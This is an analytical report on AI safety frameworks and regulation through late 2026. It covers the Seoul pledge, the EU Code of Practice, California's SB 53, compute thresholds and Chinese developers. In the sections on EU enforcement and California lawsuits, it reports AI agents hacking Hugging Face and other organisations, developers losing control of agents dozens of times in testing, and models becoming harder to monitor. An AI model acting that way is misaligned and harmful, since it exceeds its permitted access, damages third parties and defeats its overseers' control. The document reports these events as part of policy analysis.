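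METR found no framework from the institute in December 2025. Its distance from the frontier only partly excuses this, since NVIDIA published a framework without having any frontier models. The institute's funding may matter more, because a state research body has fewer investors and customers to reassure than a company does. It may also have felt less need than G42 to impress American suppliers. There is no public account of its reasons, and it may simply have lost interest in a promise that no one was enforcing.

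### IBM and Samsung: documents that did not count

IBM and Samsung each published something, though neither was training frontier models in February 2025. The main language model in Granite 3.0, IBM's latest major release at the time, had 8 billion parameters, and Samsung built its Gauss models mainly for its own devices and staff.

IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and METR left the summary off its list because IBM had not published "a safety framework for managing severe AI risks". Samsung's document is called a safety framework, but it covers only on-device AI, so it would not apply to a much larger model trained by Samsung to run in a data centre.

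Leaving out the IBM and Samsung documents is debatable, because METR's list includes Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA even though METR found no capability thresholds in their frameworks. Counting IBM and Samsung would raise the total from twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) to fourteen (70%). The better reason to leave them out is that neither document deals with severe risks from highly capable general-purpose models.

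### What missing the deadline cost

Companies that missed the deadline faced few consequences beyond some bad publicity. The Midas Project published its report nine days after the deadline, and its executive director, Tyler Johnston, called on every signatory to follow through. His colleague Jimmy Pham warned that companies could gain the "reputational benefits of safety promises" without keeping them, and said that governments and civil society had a critical role in preventing this.

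The governments did not visibly take up that role. The pledge included no penalties, and no public rebuke of a late company has surfaced from Britain or South Korea. Other governments still worked with companies that had missed the deadline. In July 2025, when xAI's promised update was about two months overdue, the US Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Mistral had contracts with the French government in 2025, and state authorities helped test its new model in 2026.

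Pham's worry about reputations proved justified, at least in a small way. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave the four companies without frameworks some credit for having signed safety commitments. Mistral, one of the four, therefore gained slightly from a promise it had not kept, although it still received an F for safety frameworks.

It is hard to show that criticism made any of the six publish. Only xAI went on to finish a framework, and its timing fits the European and Californian laws at least as well as the criticism. The European Commission now has powers that the Seoul governments never had. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. She also warns that it still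 depends partly on the companies' own definitions of what is safe and what counts as a frontier model.

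## August 2025 to January 2027: legal deadlines in Europe and the United States

The Seoul pledge had a deadline but no penalty for missing it. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027.

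### The EU Code of Practice

The duty to write a framework comes from a Code of Practice, not from the AI Act itself. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A developer that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

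The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and its drafters assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Each company must describe its tiers of risk, the protections it would need at each tier, and who is responsible for what. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The nine elements METR found in the voluntary frameworks do not include such forecasts.

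Under this chapter of the Code, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Amazon and xAI both signed the chapter, although METR had found no condition for halting development in either company's own framework. On paper, the Code therefore commits them to more than their frameworks did, but this may make little difference in practice because each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul pledge.

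Companies must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that a framework is inadequate. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template for writing a framework, based mainly on the chapter, and anyone may copy it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for deciding who oversees, owns and monitors risks, and who provides assurance.

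### Whether the Code requires publication

The Code requires signatories to show their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, but does not generally require them to publish anything.

Under Measure 1.4, a company must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework within five business days of approving it. Measure 10.2 requires the company to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the company's safeguards. No summary is required if all the company's models qualify as "similarly safe or safer" models, which the Code defines by comparison with models already considered safe. Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the company makes the first judgement,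 and outsiders might never learn if the AI Office disagreed.

Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on 2 March 2026 that its new model is covered, and plans to release the model on 20 March. The developer must approve its framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before the release, so the deadline is 6 March. The AI Office must have the full text by 13 March, a week before the release. The developer might not have published any of it by the release date.

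A developer can therefore comply fully with the Code and still count as a non-adopter, and Mistral may be in this position. Even a published text may be incomplete. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of its framework under the Code, so there is probably a fuller version that only officials have read. Differences between companies' public EU frameworks partly reflect how much each company chose to reveal.

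### Who signed the Code

Euronews reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission updates its list of signatories as it confirms signatures. The list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), names 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax are not on the list.

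The list of signatories is a poor guide to which companies have published a framework. Meta, NVIDIA, G42 and Naver have published frameworks but are not on the list, while Mistral signed without publishing one. Many of the companies on the list, such as the image-generation company Black Forest Labs, probably have no model that poses systemic risk. The Commission lets such companies sign the safety chapter, but they have few obligations under it until they build a more capable model.

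### The Commission's first use of its powers

Developers had duties under the Act for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, by demanding information from some of the most advanced developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name them, but said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they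 monitor models after release. A company that ignores such a request can expect a second request and then a fine. Fines for breaking the Act itself can reach 3% of annual turnover.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, presumably because many of the Act's duties concern models on the European market. The Code is clearer, since its signatories also agree to manage risks during development.

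*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission had asked both companies for more details. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter from three nonprofits, joined by several researchers and members of the European Parliament. The signatories wanted the Commission to be ready to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removing models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

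No fine under these rules had become public by early December 2026. The questions known so far are about security and incidents, and no company has published a previously private framework because of them.

### California's SB 53

California went further than the EU by requiring developers to publish their frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he called it a blueprint for other states.

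California's SB 53 requires frameworks from developers above set levels of compute and revenue. A framework must cover catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) lists other required topics, including the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the developer's internal use of its own models. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them within 30 days of any material change. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

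California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in annual turnover up to $300 million.

SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach, arguing that companies hold much of the expertise and that rules written while the evidence is thin could entrench bad methods. It recommends that companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and that governments check their claims. However, the report treats how detailed a framework must be as something California still has to work out. Until it does, companies have a reason to make vague commitments, because it is hard to prove that a company broke one.

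### What developers published around the California date

The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded the frameworks that five leading developers had in force in November 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect. The table lists each framework with the next document the company is known to have published.

| Developer | In force in November 2025 | Next known document | Link to the new laws |
|---|---|---|---|
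| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Written for SB 53 and other rules |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (30 December 2025) | States that it complies with SB 53 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Unclear |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | Unclear |
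| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Written for SB 53 and the EU Code |

Anthropic was the first to separate its legal duties from its voluntary promises. Its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and covers practices that may go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew.

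Two months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though it did so openly and not in the quiet way it had warned about. But the promise was in its voluntary policy, which it keeps separate from its compliance framework. Having two documents gives any company an incentive to put its ambitious promises in the one that regulators don't enforce. The compliance document may then come to promise little more than the law requires.

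OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Its Preparedness Framework was already public, so the delay was not necessarily a breach. OpenAI now names the newer document as its framework under California law, and parts of it are stricter than the Preparedness Framework. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, close to California's figures, while the Preparedness Framework counts only much larger disasters as severe harm. It also covers manipulation, a risk similar to the persuasion category that OpenAI removed in 2025. OpenAI probably added it because the EU Code lists the ability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" as a source of systemic risk.

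### Alleged violations in California

Less than four months after OpenAI published that document, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused the company of breaking it. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group alleged at least three violations of SB 53. They said OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said companies could choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through". OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied, and pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks.

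The allegation is stronger for some risks than for others. For cyberattacks, the missing tier may be a formality, because OpenAI had publicly rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and the top cyber tier in its newer document describes almost the same ability. For manipulation, OpenAI had called its approach exploratory and had not yet defined any tiers. The gap is most serious for loss of control, because OpenAI had defined three tiers for it, and the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment that could substitute for them.

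OpenAI left out the assessment in the same year that its agents broke into Hugging Face. It might answer that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and that it had called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. A court might accept that, but the break-in makes it a weak excuse.

That incident also led California Attorney General Rob Bonta to announce a formal investigation in August 2026. The same month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). At the end of September, the Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*,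 2026).

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, failed to follow its internal policies, and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

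The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state may have preferred nuisance law because it allows the state to ask a court to order OpenAI to remove the danger, whereas SB 53's fines are small. SB 53 could still matter because the unfair-competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. But the lawsuit is mainly about the hacking, not the missing risk tiers, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

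### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer that already complies with SB 53 will probably have most of the text its framework needs, but it will have to report incidents faster.

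Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. They could partly solve the problem the European letter-writers complained about, if auditors get enough access to check companies' claims about themselves.

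According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that the federal government codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Anthropic has also asked for a federal transparency standard. Both companies already did much of what these rules require, so complying with a national version would take them less work than it would take a developer starting from nothing.

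### New adopters or new versions?

No developer is known to have published its first framework because of these laws. All twelve companies that met the broad definition by December 2025 had already met it by March 2025, months before the EU's duties began. The trackers could have missed a company, since METR's list covers only Seoul signatories and the Future of Life Institute follows only a handful of leading developers. But a first framework from a well-known developer would have been hard to miss.

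xAI is the nearest thing to an exception, because it replaced its draft with a final version in the month the EU's duties began. If the law hurried xAI along, Europe gained one adopter under the strict definition.

Some companies may also have published early because they expected regulation. The AI Act was already law when seven companies published around the Paris summit, but the Seoul deadline fits the dates much better. The final Code did not appear until July 2025, and it did not require general publication.

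The main reason for the lack of new adopters is that lawmakers mostly required what the leading companies were already doing. Anthropic described SB 53 similarly. The developers that still had no framework were mostly in China or Europe, or had models well behind the frontier. Mistral, the most prominent European developer without one, could comply with the Code without publishing anything.

The laws have had more effect on companies that already had frameworks. OpenAI wrote down a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the one it had chosen for itself. A company covered by SB 53 also can't lawfully drop severe risks from its framework, as Naver did in July 2026. The Midas Project could cite a law with penalties when it accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework, but it had no such law to cite when companies missed the Paris deadline.

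## Developers that the framework laws leave out

The new laws brought in no new adopters partly because they cover so few companies. Each law applies only to developers above a coverage threshold, a set level of training compute or revenue. Most AI companies are far below it, and lawmakers intended to leave them out. The harder cases are developers that fall below the threshold despite having a strong model or a great deal of money.

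### The thresholds

The EU has the lowest threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue. Officials may also designate other models, according to the European Commission's guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). A developer above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that its model is not capable enough to pose systemic risk.

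Open-source developers get a partial exemption. If they release a model under a free licence and publish its weights and basic technical details, they don't have to write documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so developers of open-source models above 10²⁵ FLOP normally have the same safety duties as developers of closed ones.

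California requires a developer to publish a framework if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the requirement by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that only a few models were thought to exceed the compute threshold, and the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* put the number at three.

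A company that meets the compute condition but not the revenue condition is a "frontier developer" with lighter duties. It doesn't need a framework and doesn't have to summarise its risk assessments. When it releases a model, it must still publish a short report with facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. The law's fines apply only to large developers, but a whistleblower could still sue a smaller one, and the state might be able to use its unfair-competition law against it.

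New York originally planned a different test, but its final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses California's two thresholds and also reserves its fines for large developers. It exempts universities' academic research. Illinois uses the same thresholds (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Its framework requirement starts only in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

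| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue at which a framework is due | No minimum | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Framework duty starts | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time for smaller frontier developers to report incidents | No separate rule | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

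### A rich laboratory with few customers

Suppose a laboratory called Cedar has raised $3 billion from investors and earns $40 million a year. It trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes

6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cedar is above the compute threshold in Europe and in all three American states. If it offers the model in Europe, it has the full duties for systemic risk. The states don't require it to have a framework, because its revenue is less than a tenth of the minimum. If its revenue rose to $600 million in 2027, California would require a framework from January 2028.

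Cedar would have even fewer duties if it did not release the model. California requires the short report only when a model is released, and only large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The EU's duties mostly concern models on the European market. Yet the dangers that frameworks are supposed to cover include a secret model that automates AI research.

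New York's earlier test would probably have covered Cedar. The bill that legislators first passed applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). If each of Cedar's chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, its training run takes about 83 million chip-hours and costs about $167 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York dropped the spending test to match California. A spending test seems better suited to a developer like Cedar, because it counts money spent on compute whether it came from investors or customers.

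### A strong model trained cheaply

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those count in the rule of thumb. DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the main training run took about

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group, published almost the same estimate, 3.4 × 10²⁴. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek put the rental cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

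DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on V3, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Both DeepSeek models are now old, but a model trained with as little compute today would still fall below every threshold. The Commission could designate such a model if it judged it capable enough, but California officials have no such power. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

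### Developers outside the laws in 2026

Safe Superintelligence is the best-known real company that resembles Cedar. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. With no product, it would be far below the revenue threshold, and it has not disclosed how much compute it uses. It is not known to have published a framework, but the main trackers don't cover it.

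Magic published a safety framework voluntarily, although it was probably below the compute threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations that California later chose. If its 8,000 chips each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would have to run continuously for about a year to reach that threshold.

Mistral, the most capable European developer, may fall between the European and American thresholds, though probably not by design. If each of the 3,800 chips that trained Mistral Large 4 performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a reasonable guess for recent hardware, they would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month and the American threshold of 10²⁶ in about ten months. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If it is roughly right and the training run took less than ten months, European law requires Mistral to manage systemic risk but lets it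 keep its framework private, and the American laws don't require it to publish one.

The laws do not exempt foreign developers just because people only download their models. Under California's law, a company deploys a model by making it available for others to use, copy or modify, which would include posting the weights online. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it might cover a foreign model if a downloaded copy runs on a server in Manhattan.

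These developers are more likely to be exempt because of their compute or revenue, since free downloads bring in no money. Alibaba's group revenue is far above $500 million, so it would be exempt only if its models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has published a framework. Even if a foreign developer exceeded both thresholds, a state attorney general might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

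### Arguments for and against thresholds

The main argument for thresholds is that they spare small firms. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A company with 20 staff and an ordinary chatbot would gain little from hiring specialists to test whether the chatbot can help make a nerve agent.

Numerical thresholds are also simple to apply, because a company can work out before training begins which duties it will have. Under a law based on dangerous capabilities, a company would have to test its model before it knew whether the law required testing. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company meets the numerical thresholds, because many developers don't disclose their compute and private companies often don't disclose their revenue.

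Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes critics' fear that companies will stay slightly under 10²⁶ FLOP or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. The incentive to do so seems weak for now, because few companies would give up a better model or millions of dollars in sales to avoid writing a document that their competitors already publish. It would strengthen if the laws required expensive audits, as Illinois plans to do from 2028.

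The more serious objection is that compute is becoming a worse sign of what a model can do. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had already argued that a fixed compute threshold could catch routine development while missing smaller models with worrying abilities. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take less than 10²⁵ by 2030, and a developer could reproduce it without meeting either threshold.

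Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, makes this worse. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that its R1 model had helped generate. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a difficult mathematics competition. California's law counts the compute used for a model's original training and later modifications, but doesn't appear to count the compute used to train the model it learned from. A distilled model can therefore have much of a covered model's skill without triggering any of the same legal duties for its developer.

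An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. But the bill applied mainly to developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models. It would therefore have covered a small model that OpenAI distilled from its own large one, but probably not one that a start-up distilled from an OpenAI model. The final law has no distillation clause.

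Compute thresholds are still useful because the most capable models tend to take enormous amounts of compute, and new dangers are likely to appear in those models first. The thresholds are much worse at covering developers that follow a year or two later, when the same abilities cost less to build and are sometimes available for anyone to download. SB 53's legislators acknowledged this gap, writing that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

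### Proposals to change the thresholds

In Europe, most of the pressure has been over whether the threshold is out of date. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission had made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on the strongest models, but raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP might also release Mistral from its safety duties.

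In the United States, an Anthropic draft bill circulating in Congress in October 2026 would reportedly set the threshold at the EU's level, 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about the threshold, because at the prices in the Cedar example, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. Adding a minimum for revenue or total compute spending would answer most of his objection.

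California may go furthest in covering these developers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, published by the governor's office on 18 November 2026, recommends baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. Its list of recommendations gives no minimum company size. Taken literally, the standards would apply even to a two-person company adapting someone else's chatbot. That is very unlikely to be the intention, so legislators will have to decide which companies to cover.

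The proposal would also move California away from letting companies write their own rules. John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency rather than detailed rules, because AI changes faster than such rules can. His argument is stronger on testing standards than on which developers a law should cover. Publishing a framework would be easy for a laboratory like Cedar, whereas independent tests at every stage could be a real burden for a small company.

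*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie's report on SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office that month, has promised to move quickly on legislation based on the November recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

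## 2024 to 2026: Chinese developers without published frameworks

Most of the capable developers that have never published a framework are Chinese. Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish one when they signed the Seoul pledge. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun never signed it. None of the ten was known to have published a framework by early December 2026, although several had begun to disclose much more about the safety of individual models.

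### Ten companies and no known framework

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek until 3 June 2026 and found no framework at any of them. METR last listed MiniMax and 01.AI in December 2025, as companies without a published framework. None of the main trackers follows the other five companies, so the only evidence that they lack a framework is that nobody has reported one.

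*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newspaper column published on 1 December, describes new safety measures at five of the ten companies. It mentions no first framework from a leading Chinese developer, though one would have been an obvious thing to include. But a newspaper column is weaker evidence than a search, so under the codebook the records of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek still end on 3 June.

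| Company | Signed the Seoul pledge | Latest search for a framework | Notable safety step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 21 May 2024 | June 2026 | Delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| MiniMax | 7 February 2025 | December 2025 | None known |
| 01.AI | 7 February 2025 | December 2025 | None known |
| DeepSeek | No | June 2026 | Paid for an outside test of V4 Pro |
| Alibaba | No | June 2026 | Kept its most powerful model closed |
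| Moonshot | No | None known | Reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| ByteDance | No | None known | Set up a safety department |
| Tencent | No | None known | Published an 81-page system card for Hy4 |
| Baidu | No | None known | None known |
| StepFun | No | None known | None known |

Zhipu has gone the longest without publishing the framework it promised. It signed with the first sixteen companies, and more than 24 months had passed by the Future of Life Institute's last check. It is the most open of the three Chinese companies in the institute's index, and the only one that answered the institute's survey. The reviewers credited it with some useful procedures for handling incidents and for reducing threats from models it uses internally.

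The institute gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D- for safety frameworks, though neither has one, and gave DeepSeek an F. The institute says all three ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

01.AI resembles Inflection, the American signatory that had stopped competing at the frontier before its framework was due. In January 2025, 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said the company would no longer try to train the very largest models. It signed the pledge the following month, for reasons that are unclear. It still planned to train smaller models, so it can still be counted as a signatory, but it is a poor example of a frontier developer that refuses to publish.

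That excuse doesn't apply to MiniMax, which kept releasing large models after it signed. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, the same week as Zhipu. Both companies could afford lawyers and auditors to go public, so they could also have afforded to write a framework the length of Naver's.

The other seven broke no promise by publishing nothing. Some of them had made promises at home, though.

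### The domestic commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, signed the AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, organised the commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how they manage safety, and support research on the safety of advanced systems.

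Much of this overlaps with what is in a framework. But a company could keep all of these promises without naming an ability that would make a model too dangerous to release, or saying what it would do if a model had that ability. Companies that sign the Seoul pledge agree to decide what would make them stop.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a document that looks like a frontier safety framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It covers misuse in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, as well as loss of control.

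The framework uses "red lines" to mark risks that nobody should tolerate and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings. A model below the yellow lines is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it with routine monitoring. If a model crosses a yellow line but not a red one, the developer should add safeguards and restrict who can use it. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development, or both. Google DeepMind uses its alert thresholds and critical capability levels in a similar way.

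The laboratory also used the method to assess about 20 Chinese and Western models. None crossed a red line. All were in the green zone for hacking, and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The newsletter Import AI remarked on how similar the findings were to those of Western laboratories.

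Those results are now out of date. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that the risk indices on Concordia's monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Any of the ten companies could adopt the Shanghai framework by announcing, in about a page, that it will apply the rules to its own models. None is known to have done so. A Chinese text has been available to copy since mid-2025, so the difficulty of writing a framework can't explain the lack of one. A company that adopted it would still have to run the tests and be ready to stop, which is much harder.

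### What the Chinese state requires

Chinese developers work under rules that American developers do not face. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public in China has had to assess the service's security and, if the service could influence public opinion, file it with the authorities. Regulators can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, a power that the governments behind the Seoul commitments did not have.

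The testing concentrates on what a model says. A 2024 standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including threats to state security, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They draw at least 300 more from a separate bank of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.

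Suppose a model gives 920 acceptable answers out of 1,000 and refuses 290 of the 300 forbidden questions. It passes both tests, at 92% and about 97%. These scores are almost no help in judging whether it could find an unknown flaw in an operating system if someone gave it tools and a week of computing time, which a framework is supposed to make a company find out.

The rules also don't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. This makes the filing system a poor substitute for a framework, because frameworks exist largely to catch dangers before a model reaches the public. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese regulation probably slows developers of public-facing products but is unlikely to hold back work at the frontier.

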